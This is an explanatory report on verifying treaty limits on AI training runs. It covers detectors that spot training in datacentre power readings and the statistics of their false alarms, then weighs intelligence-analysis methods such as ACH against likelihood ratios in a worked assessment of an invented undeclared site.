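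*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for this rhythm in readings from a single meter on the whole facility. It uses a method adapted from sonar and gravitational-wave research. The detector splits five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each of 23 frequencies in each frame. It then finds the highest-scoring sequence of frequencies, one per frame, subtracting points whenever the frequency changes. A training run scores highly because one rhythm persists from frame to frame, even if it speeds up or slows down a little. The detector reports training when the score passes a threshold that only 1% of recordings without a large training run exceed.

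Slow changes in the rhythm matter because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so an overheating chip or a congested network can delay the whole run. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of training runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately. The new detector caught all of these, and still caught 96% when the rhythm drifted most. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detection therefore has a likelihood ratio of at least 96 for training over inference.

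A ratio of 96 would raise a 10% probability of training to 91%, but all the power readings behind it are synthetic. Kimpson and colleagues generated 200 recordings of each kind from a mathematical model, because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary. The training half of the model uses published figures for real data centres. They built the inference half themselves from descriptions of how such systems schedule work, and have not checked it against measured power. The false-alarm rate, which is the ratio's denominator, depends on this weaker half. It is also based on only two false alarms in 200 recordings. If the true rate were 2% instead of 1%, the ratio would be 48.

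Innocent work can also trigger the detector. Kimpson and colleagues give examples including scientific programs that repeat a similar cycle, large batches of inference jobs such as bulk evaluations, and servers that only read customers' prompts. Even a chip's power-management circuit can produce a rhythm. If 5% of inference sites run work of this kind and always set off the alarm, the overall false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 6%, and the ratio falls from 96 to 16. A verifier could list the known innocent rhythms at each facility and ignore them, but an operator who knew the list could disguise prohibited work by imitating one of those rhythms.

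Observing a facility for longer helps the verifier, but it takes more than counting alarms. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so at the 1% rate an innocent facility would trigger about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the scores from successive windows into a single verdict on the facility, which wrongly flagged 3 of 2,000 simulated innocent days. Operators who disguised their training lowered the detection rate, but usually made the training considerably slower or less efficient.

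### Why accuracy is not a likelihood ratio

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 AI models or did other work, such as sorting numbers. Their classifier correctly identified 97% of the recordings as training, inference or non-AI work, even for models that were not in its training data.

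Accuracy combines missed training and false alarms, so 97% accuracy can't simply be converted into a ratio of 97 to 3, or about 32. Of the 930 recordings, 510 were of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other work, and a 3% error rate means about 28 mistakes. The ratio depends on how many of those mistakes were missed training and how many were false alarms.

| If all 28 mistakes were | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
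|---|---|---|---|
| Training that the classifier missed | 94.5% | 0% | Unlimited in this sample |
| Inference or other work that it called training, compared with both together | 100% | 6.7% | 15 |
| Inference that it called training, compared with inference alone | 100% | 16.5% | 6 |

Accuracy also depends on the mix of recordings. A program that labeled every recording "training" would be right 54.8% of the time on this set, but its likelihood ratio would be 1.

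*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a classifier on readings that Nvidia chips already produce about themselves, such as temperature, memory use and power, taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. The classifier was 98.2% accurate. More usefully for an analyst, it detected 98.9% of training and raised a false alarm on 3.06% of everything else, so it was about 32 times as likely to flag training as other work.

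Rahman and Tajdari also report that 97.4% of the classifier's "training" verdicts were correct (its precision). That figure depends on how common training is, and more than half the recordings in their set were of training. If one chip in a hundred were training, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 32 would raise the probability that the chip was training to only about 25%. The readings also come from hardware the operator controls, so the results hold only if something stops the operator from falsifying the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp used an external probe to avoid that problem.

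False-alarm rates may not carry over to other people's work, either. In a later study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) ran two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on his own recordings. One version misclassified 2.4% of his prompt-reading work as training. The other, which had also learned from examples of disguised training, misclassified all of it. At a site that does mostly prompt-reading, an alarm from that second version would have a ratio of no more than 1. Before using a published rate, an analyst should test the classifier on permitted work from the site she is monitoring.

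### Comparing the work with a declaration

In the same study, Kimpson took a different approach and trained a detector only on declared work. It flags anything else, so nobody has to supply examples of every possible violation. This is another case of a rule creating evidence, because if an agreement requires operators to declare all their work, any undeclared work is an anomaly.

He recorded the current drawn by one H200 for 23.4 hours. The declared activities were processing prompts, generating answers and idling. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, 0.6% of those spent generating answers and 0.1% of those spent idle. A flag was therefore about 170 times as likely during training as during answer generation.

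But the detector was also in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip did undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, so the ratio for training over an undeclared physics simulation, for example, is about 1. Kimpson says an alarm means that work is undeclared, not that it is training, and compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but doesn't settle it. The operator might have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the plan.

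Inspectors can also make mistakes when setting up the detector. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference recordings, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle, which an inspector would easily notice. A different setup error would be harder to notice. It made the detector miss all 188 training episodes he had placed within declared work, and the detector raised no alarms while the chip generated answers, so an inspector would have seen no sign of a problem. She can guard against this by having the chip do some training that she knows about and checking that the alarm goes off. Until she has done so, she has no detection rate for the monitor and can't treat a lack of alarms as evidence that no prohibited training took place.

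The other difficulty is scale. In continuous use, the detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, monitors on 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Kimpson tested only one small model on one chip, so nobody yet knows how the method would perform on a hall full of chips serving many models.

### From detecting training to proving a breach

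All of these detectors are meant to establish what the chips were doing. Under a rule that banned all training, reliably detecting training would come close to proving a breach. The proposals compared earlier permit some training, so detecting it proves much less under them.

Suppose that 30% of permitted sites train models within the limit and the other 70% do inference. A detector that catches 96% of training and has a 1% false-alarm rate on inference will flag 0.3 × 96% + 0.7 × 1%, or 29.5%, of permitted sites. An alarm is then 0.96 ÷ 0.295, or about 3.3, times as likely at a prohibited site as at a permitted one. The alarm that raised the probability of training from 10% to 91% would raise the probability of a breach from 10% to only 27%. A perfect detector would do little better, because with 30% of permitted sites training, the ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.3.

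Cook, Evett and colleagues made a similar distinction in another 1998 paper, on what they called a hierarchy of propositions. Whether the glass on a suspect's jumper came from a certain window is a separate question from whether he broke that window, or whether he committed burglary. Evidence can nearly settle one of these questions and leave the next unresolved. In AI monitoring, the rhythm of a power supply helps to show that training took place, but an analyst needs evidence about whatever the rule limits to show a breach.

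If the rule limits the size of a training run, the duration of training helps tell the hypotheses apart. At their full rated speed, 10,000 H100 chips need about 11.6 days to reach a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. If a reliable monitor shows that the hall trained for only a week in total, it can't have broken the limit on its own. If it trained for forty days, it may have trained one large model or four smaller ones, and the power supply may look much the same. The analyst would need training records or saved copies of the model to tell which. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone constrain hidden computation only weakly, though re-running the declared work tightens the constraint.

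Inspectors need to test the model to check compliance with a limit on capabilities, but for a rule about purpose they need evidence such as internal messages.

### Which check answers which question

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four parts, and few checks are good at all four. The verifier needs to know that operators described their declared work truthfully, that this work obeys the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that nobody has undeclared chips.

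| Check | Question it answers best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing power use with the declaration | Did these chips do anything undeclared? | What the undeclared work was, and what chips elsewhere did |
| Re-running part of a declared job | Did the operator describe the job truthfully? | Jobs that the operator did not declare |
| Testing the declared model | Does this model break the rule? | Whether there are other models |
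| Inspecting the site | Are the declared chips here, and are there more? | What the chips have computed |
| Interviewing staff | What was the work for, and do people's accounts agree? | Whether the staff have rehearsed a story |
| Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers | Is there a run or a site that nobody declared? | Whether silence means there is nothing to report |

A violator will look for the weakest part of a verification system, so the system is roughly as strong as that part, as Baker and colleagues point out. If monitors catch 95% of illegal runs in declared halls but searches find only 20% of undeclared halls, a violator who knows both figures will build an undeclared hall if he can afford to, and the realistic detection rate is close to 20%. Spending more on monitors for the declared halls would barely raise that rate, while better searches or more whistleblowers could raise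 it a lot.

Insiders are unusual because they might answer any of the four questions. Baker and colleagues also think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready sooner than most of the technical checks, since they have precedents and don't need new devices. But nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

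Whistleblowers are most useful against the largest projects, because more people know about them. As a rough calculation, suppose each person who knows about an illegal run has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance of at least one report is 87%. If 20 know, it is 18%. When no report comes, the likelihood ratio is about 0.13 in the first case, which is good evidence of compliance, and about 0.82 in the second, which is very weak evidence. Real violators would choose people they trust, so both detection rates are probably too high.

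A report of a violation can be strong evidence if honest sites seldom attract false reports. Some honest sites will attract them, from people who have a grudge or have misunderstood something. The analyst can reduce this problem by asking for details she can check, such as the dates of the run or the room where the chips are. An insider who describes a real violation should get most of these right, but someone who is guessing probably won't.

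Interviews can supply similar details, especially if inspectors question people separately and compare their answers. Honest people often contradict each other in small ways, so a contradiction is useful only if a real job would seldom produce it. For example, two engineers may disagree about which week a run finished, but they should agree on whether it took place.

A second piece of evidence helps most when it tests the innocent explanation that the first did not rule out. If a power monitor's alarm might come from a large batch of inference jobs, the operator's job records or an employee's report would help the analyst more than a second power monitor.

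### The cost of letting inspectors in

The checks that best separate prohibited work from permitted work tend to be the most intrusive. Satellite images reveal little that matters to the operator, but they also provide little evidence of whether a violation has occurred. Inspectors could settle that question by examining the training code and the finished model, which the operator most wants to protect.

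Vaynman and Volpe argue that this conflict explains much of the history of arms control. In their theory, an agreement has to give each side enough information to detect cheating without making a state less safe by exposing its secrets. Low distinguishability makes cheating harder to detect, so states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections. The risk of exposing secrets depends on integration, their term for how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. For example, an inspector who enters a shipyard to count battleships may also learn about other warships and commercial vessels that the agreement doesn't cover.

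Combining the two gives four situations, into which they sorted the 24 military technologies mentioned earlier.

| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on national intelligence or limited access |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

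One of their examples of failure is the attempt by the United States and the Soviet Union to limit anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War. A device that clears debris from orbit looks much like one that destroys satellites, and space technology is central to both military operations and civilian life.

The pattern fits the theory well, but the evidence is limited because the 24 technologies are split into four groups, with only a handful in each, and placing a technology in a group takes judgement. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that politics also affects whether states reach agreements, and claim only that technology has an effect of its own, other things being equal.

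AI seems to belong with the drones and cyber weapons, because permitted and prohibited training are hard to tell apart and armies and industry both use the chips. If the theory is right, governments will need intrusive checks but have strong reasons to refuse them. Even a probe on a power cable may reveal more than the operator wants. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used such physical emissions to recover the design of AI models and the numbers that define them. The meter that Kimpson and colleagues propose for a whole facility needs only two readings a second, so it should reveal much less, but inspectors could use it to answer only a narrower question.

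One possible solution, proposed by Baker and colleagues, is to let a verifier test a model without seeing it. Both sides would first examine and approve a test program. The operator would then supply the encrypted model, the verifier would supply the test questions, and secure hardware would run the program and release only the result, such as "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests of this kind with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy tools.

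This is a good reply to the problem of integration, because an inspector who receives only one word can't learn much about a bank's customers or an army's plans. If the method worked, governments could accept a far more revealing test than they would otherwise tolerate, and intensive inspections might become possible for AI, as they are for nuclear technology.

It may not work against a hostile state. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break into current versions of the secure hardware, and they say much of the technology they describe still has to be built or tested under attack. The verifier also has to know that the model she tested is the one the chips trained. An operator could submit a harmless model and keep the prohibited one elsewhere, so a "pass" is only as reliable as the evidence that accounts for the rest of the computing.

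## Checking the judgement: known errors and a worked assessment

An analyst who knows all of this can still misjudge evidence. People tend to ask how well a sign fits the hypothesis they have in mind but not how well it fits the alternative, an error psychologists call pseudodiagnosticity. They also respond less to good evidence when it comes with irrelevant details. Intelligence agencies teach analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to prevent errors like these, but experiments have found little benefit from it.

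### The pot from Coral Island

Michael Doherty and three other psychologists described pseudodiagnosticity in 1979. They gave people two hypotheses and two observations, which made four probabilities, one for each observation under each hypothesis. Participants could look up any two. To get a likelihood ratio, they had to look up the same observation under both hypotheses. The overwhelming majority chose a different pair and still drew conclusions from it.

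In *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity* (1981), Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 176 students, 167 of whom completed it. Each student imagined being a diver who had found a pot with a wide mouth and a curved handle. The pot came from either Coral Island or Shell Island, which were equally likely beforehand. The student could make two "phone calls" to the islands' museums by peeling off stickers. Each call gave the percentage of one island's pots that had one feature.

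| Feature of the pot | Coral Island | Shell Island | Likelihood ratio, Shell over Coral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide mouth | 61% | 66% | 1.08 |
| Curved handle | 52% | 58% | 1.12 |

Wide mouths and curved handles are both slightly more common among Shell Island's pots than Coral Island's. A student who asks only the Coral Island museum about these features learns that most of the island's pots have wide mouths and most have curved handles, and concludes that the pot came from there. To learn where a feature is more common, the student has to ask both museums about it.

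In a group of 87 students, only 20% did so on the first problem. They learned the correct answer after each problem, but by the fourth the figure had risen to only 33%. The other 67% all still named an island. A second group of 80 had to peel off a third sticker after each problem, so they always saw one feature's percentage for both islands. Their figure rose from 26% to 71%.

Students who got an answer right by luck stuck with a bad method. In the first group, 41 students solved the third problem using a worthless pair of calls, and all 41 chose a worthless pair again on the fourth. An analyst who happens to be right about a site may likewise keep a bad method. Even among the 68 students across both groups who were choosing the right calls by the end, only 26 could explain why they were right.

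In *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009) dispute that people's choices in such experiments are irrational. They analyse a common version in which participants start with one percentage, such as 61% for wide mouths on Coral Island, and may ask for one more. They argue that Coral Island's figure for curved handles has some value, because participants can use it when trying to name the right island, even without knowing Shell Island's figures.

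A calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that each unknown percentage is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Shell Island's figures then average 50%, so a Coral Island figure above 50% makes Coral Island more likely. Someone who knows only the 61% has a 55% chance of naming the right island. On average, learning Shell Island's figure for wide mouths would raise this to 62%, while learning Coral Island's figure for curved handles would raise it to 64%. If the starting figure is 35% instead, learning Shell Island's figure for wide mouths becomes the better choice. Crupi and colleagues report that most participants made that choice in an experiment that started from 35%.

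This is a good defence of the participants, but it won't help an analyst of AI sites. The calculation assumes that a feature's frequency on one island is unrelated to its frequency on the other. Signs that are common at prohibited sites tend to be common at civilian ones too, so the analyst can conclude little from a sign being common at prohibited sites until she has checked how common it is at civilian ones.

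### Irrelevant details

In 1981, the psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported a dilution effect, in which people make less extreme predictions about someone's behaviour when useful information is mixed with details that predict nothing. By Bayes' rule, such details have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the prediction.

People would make this error if they averaged the evidence instead of adding it. Suppose an analyst has one sign with a ratio of 40, worth 16 decibans, and three irrelevant facts, worth 0 each. The total is still 16, but the average is 4, which corresponds to a ratio of 2.5.

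Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, offer a different explanation. Their two experiments suggest that irrelevant details change how well a person seems to fit a category, so details that seem out of place weaken the prediction and typical ones can strengthen it. If this carries over to buildings, a staff nursery might make a site seem less like a secret laboratory, and blacked-out windows might make it seem more like one. If both features are just as common at civilian sites as at prohibited ones, neither should affect the judgement.

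*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the problem to everyday conversation, where listeners usually assume that what they are told is relevant. In its experiment, positive or negative information about a product influenced people less when it came with irrelevant information. An analyst who includes everything she knows about a site may therefore mislead her readers even if she has weighed each fact correctly. She should put facts whose ratio is close to 1 in an annex, where a reviewer can still find them.

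### The steps of ACH

Heuer's procedure, set out in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, has eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, with help from colleagues who have different perspectives.
2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and anything that is unexpectedly missing.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant to it.
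4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Judge how likely each hypothesis is by trying to disprove it.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would follow if they were wrong.
7. Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses.
8. Say which future events would suggest that the conclusion is wrong.

At step 5, the hypothesis with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely. Marks for consistency count for much less, because an analyst can compile a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. Heuer calls the result a rough ranking and says the analyst must make the decision rather than read it off the table.

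Software for ACH turns the marks into scores. In the version that the psychologists Christopher Karvetski and David Mandel tested, an item rated highly credible and highly relevant subtracts 4 points from a hypothesis's score if it is "very inconsistent" with the hypothesis and 2 points if it is "inconsistent". A "consistent" item leaves the score unchanged, however strongly the hypothesis predicts it.

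An analyst could reasonably call all three signs in the next table consistent with both hypotheses, since none would be surprising under either. The table uses invented figures to show that such signs can still be more likely under one hypothesis than the other.

| Sign | Probability if prohibited | Probability if civilian | ACH marks | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | Consistent with both | 3 |
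| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | Consistent with both | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | Consistent with both | 0.33 |

An analyst who followed step 4 would delete all three. But three independent signs like A would have a combined likelihood ratio of 27, which would raise a 10% probability of prohibited work to 75%.

The procedure also doesn't define "consistent". Pope and Jøsang point out that its wording leaves open whether the analyst should judge the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence or of the evidence given the hypothesis. If she follows Heuer's suggestion for extra precision and fills each cell with the probability of the evidence given that hypothesis, she has the two probabilities she needs for a likelihood ratio.

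A British defence handbook from 2013 rightly tells analysts to judge how likely each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis, but it combines those judgements badly. Analysts convert each probability to a score from 0 to 4 and add up the scores for each hypothesis. A probability above 75% scores 4, one between 50% and 75% scores 2, one between 10% and 25% scores 1, and one below 10% scores 0. A sign found at 80% of prohibited sites and 70% of civilian ones therefore gives the prohibited hypothesis a two-point lead, although its likelihood ratio is only 1.14. The written order from the first section gives a lead of only one point, although it is found at 25% of prohibited sites and 0.5% of civilian ones, a ratio of 50.

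### What the trials found

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They trained a randomly chosen half in ACH for half a day and told them to use it. The others received no training and could work however they liked.

The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population, and the analysts knew how common each of twelve characteristics was in each tribe. They could assume that the man had answered truthfully. If the characteristics are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives the Conda as his most probable tribe, with a probability of 46%.

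| | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took account of how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Ignoring the population shares was a serious mistake. Someone who ignored them but weighed all the other evidence perfectly would have given the Conda and the Acanda about a one-in-three chance each. The true probability that the person in question belonged to the Acanda, the smallest tribe, was only 8%.

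The trial was too small to settle whether ACH affects accuracy. The difference between 36% and 33% has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points either way, so the trial could have missed a large benefit or a large harm. Most of the ACH group also departed from the method. Only 5 of the 25 judged the tribes solely by the evidence against them, and 19 combined the evidence for and against. The trial therefore tested the effect of teaching ACH, which is probably what an organisation most needs to know.

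*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used vaguer evidence, closer to what analysts receive. The 227 participants were Canadian graduates recruited online. In six invented cases, they judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist, using a background check and reports from two informants. The background check used words such as "likely", and each informant had a reliability rating.

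Before seeing the cases, participants gave the probability they attached to each word and rating. Karvetski and Mandel could then use Bayes' rule to calculate what each person should have concluded from their own figures. This measures whether a person's judgements fit together (coherence), but not whether they are accurate, because the cases had no right answers.

The ACH group did no better than the control group on any measure of coherence. Given pairs of cases that were identical except that the hypotheses had swapped places, its members' answers differed by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 18 in the control group. Both groups gave the two hypotheses probabilities that totalled, on average, 13 to 21 points more than 100%, depending on the case. Both were also too cautious. The probabilities they gave, scaled to add up to 100%, were on average only 13 points away from 50%,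 while their own figures implied probabilities 33 points away.

The ACH group's ratings also showed pseudodiagnosticity, which means treating worthless evidence as if it favoured one hypothesis. If someone thinks an informant is as likely to be wrong as right, the informant's claim should count equally for both hypotheses, but participants' ratings favoured whichever one the informant had named. On average, worthless evidence had 32% of the effect of evidence they considered certain. The method did not prevent this error, but we cannot tell whether it caused it, because only the ACH group filled in tables.

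Karvetski and Mandel also review earlier trials. In one, ACH users treated two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent. In another, by Whitesmith (2019), ACH did not reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The most encouraging result is from Lehner and colleagues (2008), where, according to Dhami and colleagues, ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among those with experience. That study had only 24 participants, so neither finding is secure.

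### The case for keeping ACH

Heuer argues that ACH improves the odds of reaching the right answer, though he doesn't guarantee it. He says it also leaves an audit trail, so colleagues who disagree can find the exact cell of the table where they differ. The US National Academies likewise describe structured methods as a way to document reasoning, improve teamwork and avoid some biases.

The audit trail is an advantage, but the British trial casts doubt on how well it works. Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH reached conclusions that didn't match their tables, so a reviewer who relied on those tables would have misunderstood how they had decided.

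A better defence is that ACH may help most with thinking of hypotheses, which analysts have to do in real work but participants in the trials did not, because they received a complete list. Heuer's example is India's nuclear tests of 1998, which surprised American intelligence. Analysts had reported no indication that India would test soon. He argues that ACH would have made them consider whether India was hiding its preparations, and whether they could expect to see any evidence if it was. His argument is plausible, but it relies on hindsight.

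Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That is a fair point about weighing evidence, but they didn't test whether ACH helps people think of hypotheses or notice missing evidence.

Likelihood ratios also leave an audit trail, which is more precise because a reviewer can dispute a figure of 0.3 more easily than the word "consistent". The analyst has to include the prior odds to calculate the result. The arithmetic corrects for excessive caution in combining evidence, but the analyst has to allow for correlated evidence herself. The numbers can also look more exact than they are.

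Trials have not shown that likelihood ratios make real assessments more accurate either. The CIA's trials were inconclusive. Karvetski and Mandel cite a 2015 experiment that measured how many intelligence analysts always chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable. Brief training in Bayesian reasoning raised the share from 53% to 83%. This is another measure of coherence rather than accuracy, and it is fairly undemanding.

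Analysts should combine the two methods. ACH is a good routine for listing hypotheses, looking for missing evidence, checking critical items and saying what would change the conclusion. But analysts should weigh the evidence with probabilities instead of ACH's marks.

### A site from start to finish

Suppose a treaty bans unauthorised training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and requires owners to declare every large site. An analyst is assessing an undeclared data centre. The prohibited hypothesis is that the site took part in such a run between January and June. The civilian hypothesis covers commercial work and permitted defence work. The figures below are invented.

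She starts with prior odds of 1 to 99 because she assumes that one data centre in a hundred took part in an illegal run. The site has a large cluster of chips. Its owner won't say what the chips are used for and has a defence contract.

| Evidence | Probability if prohibited | Probability if civilian | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability of prohibited work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 1 to 99 | 1.0% |
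| Large cluster | 88% | 80% | 1.1 | 1.1 to 99 | 1.1% |
| Secrecy | 75% | 60% | 1.25 | 1.375 to 99 | 1.4% |
| Defence contract | 36% | 30% | 1.2 | 1.65 to 99 | 1.6% |
| Failure to declare | 80% | 2% | 40 | 66 to 99 | 40% |

The cluster, the secrecy and the contract have a combined ratio of 1.65, so they raise the probability only from 1% to 1.6%. The missing declaration, with the ratio of 40 from the earlier example, then raises it to 40%.

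Counting sites gives the same result. Of 10,000 data centres, 100 are prohibited and 9,900 are civilian. About 19 of the prohibited ones and 28.5 of the civilian ones would show all four signs, so 40% of the sites with all four signs are prohibited.

ACH would favour prohibited work, even though the probability that the site is innocent is 60%. The cluster, secrecy and contract are consistent with both hypotheses, so the analyst would delete them. That leaves the missing declaration, which is consistent with prohibited work and inconsistent with civilian work. If the prior odds of prohibited work were 1 to 999, the probability of innocence would be 94%, but the table would be the same.

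The analyst next changes one input at a time to see which ones matter. The high value for the cluster, the secrecy and the contract is the ceiling, 1 ÷ *f*.

| Input | Low value | Probability | High value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 999 | 6% | 1 to 19 | 78% |
| Large cluster | 1 | 38% | 1.25 | 43% |
| Secrecy | 1 | 35% | 1.67 | 47% |
| Defence contract | 1 | 36% | 3.33 | 65% |
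| Failure to declare | 8 | 12% | 80 | 57% |

The prior odds and the missing declaration matter most. The probability is about 1% if both are at their low values and 87% if both are at their high values. The contract appears to matter only if every violator has one, which is hard to believe. She would learn little from more research on the size of the cluster.

The prior odds also have to describe the right group of sites. If she estimated that one *large* data centre in a hundred is prohibited, she has already taken the size of the cluster into account and should give that size a likelihood ratio of 1.

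Multiplying the four ratios assumes that the signs are independent under each hypothesis, and here they probably aren't. Defence contractors tend to be secretive. If secretive owners are equally likely to have a defence contract whether their work is prohibited or civilian, the contract is no further evidence once she knows about the secrecy, and the final probability is 36%.

A more serious problem is that the missing declaration, the best evidence in the case, may also be related to the defence work. Across all civilian sites, 2% go undeclared. But armed forces dislike publishing lists of their facilities, and their contractors may wrongly believe that they are exempt. Suppose that 10% of permitted sites with secretive owners and defence contracts go undeclared, while the rate for similar prohibited sites is still 80%. The ratio for the missing declaration is then 8, and the probability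 of prohibited work is about 12%. So the contract, though weak evidence by itself, can greatly reduce how much the missing declaration counts as evidence of prohibited work.

The analyst can ask the owner to explain. With the response rates from the earlier example and a ratio of 40 for the missing declaration, the probability of prohibited work would rise to 82% if the owner still hadn't declared the site after a month, and fall to 18% if the owner had. An inspection that requires a probability of 50% is not justified yet, but it would be if the month passed without a declaration.

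### Putting the result into words

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American standard for analytic writing, assigns words to ranges of probability. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "roughly even chance" means 45% to 55%, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. The probability of a violation at this site is 40%, so the directive's word for it is "unlikely". A minister who read only that word might ignore the site, even though it is forty times as likely to be breaking the treaty as an average one.

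Forensic scientists use a different scale, which measures the strength of evidence. In a 2015 guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, a likelihood ratio from 2 to 10 is "weak support" for one proposition over another, 10 to 100 is "moderate support", and 1,000 to 10,000 is "strong support". The four signs have a combined ratio of 66, so they give moderate support to the prohibited hypothesis.

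Both descriptions are correct, and the report needs to include both, because a reader who sees only the forensic wording may commit the prosecutor's fallacy.

The assessment should also give its probabilities as numbers. Karvetski and Mandel's participants took "likely" to mean 68% on average and "highly likely" to mean 77%, only nine points more. The directive puts "very likely" at 80% or more.

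The directive also tells analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions, and consider alternatives. They may state their confidence in a judgement, but not in the same sentence as its probability, because readers confuse the two. "Low confidence" in a 40% estimate means that new information could easily change it, not that the true figure is lower.

### A reviewer's checklist

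A colleague who did not work on the assessment should check it before it goes out, using these questions:

- Has the analyst named the rule, the dates and the act that would break it?
- Did she write down the permitted explanations before weighing the evidence, and does any of them predict all of it?
- Has she given each sign a probability under both hypotheses, and said whether she counted, borrowed, derived or asked for it?
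- Is any ratio higher than the number of civilian cases she checked can support?
- Which signs might have a common cause? Has she estimated each one's probability given the others?
- For each search that found nothing, how likely was it to find a violator who was hiding?
- Do the probabilities of the hypotheses add up to 100%?
- Would she have given the evidence the same weight if it had pointed the other way, or if the site had been in her own country?
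- Which input, if it were wrong, would change what the government should do?

The question about evidence pointing the other way comes from research on confirmation bias. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment in which people were less quick to dismiss conflicting evidence after imagining how they would have responded if it had supported the opposite conclusion.

The analyst could report on the invented site as follows:

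> This site is unlikely (about 40%) to have taken part in an unauthorised training run above 10²⁵ FLOP between January and June. The main alternatives are commercial work that the owner forgot to declare, and permitted defence work that the owner wrongly believed was exempt. Before considering the evidence, analysts assumed a 1% probability of a violation. Most of the increase comes from the missing declaration, which they judge to be 40 times as likely at a prohibited site as at a permitted one. The large cluster (1.1 times), the owner's secrecy (1.25 times) and the defence contract (1.2 times) together less than double the odds. Analysts have low confidence in the estimate because they know little about how often permitted defence sites go undeclared. If one in ten does, the probability of a violation is about 12%. The inspectorate has asked the owner to declare the site within a month.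 If the owner does so, the probability will fall to about 18%. If not, it will rise to about 82% and analysts will recommend an inspection.
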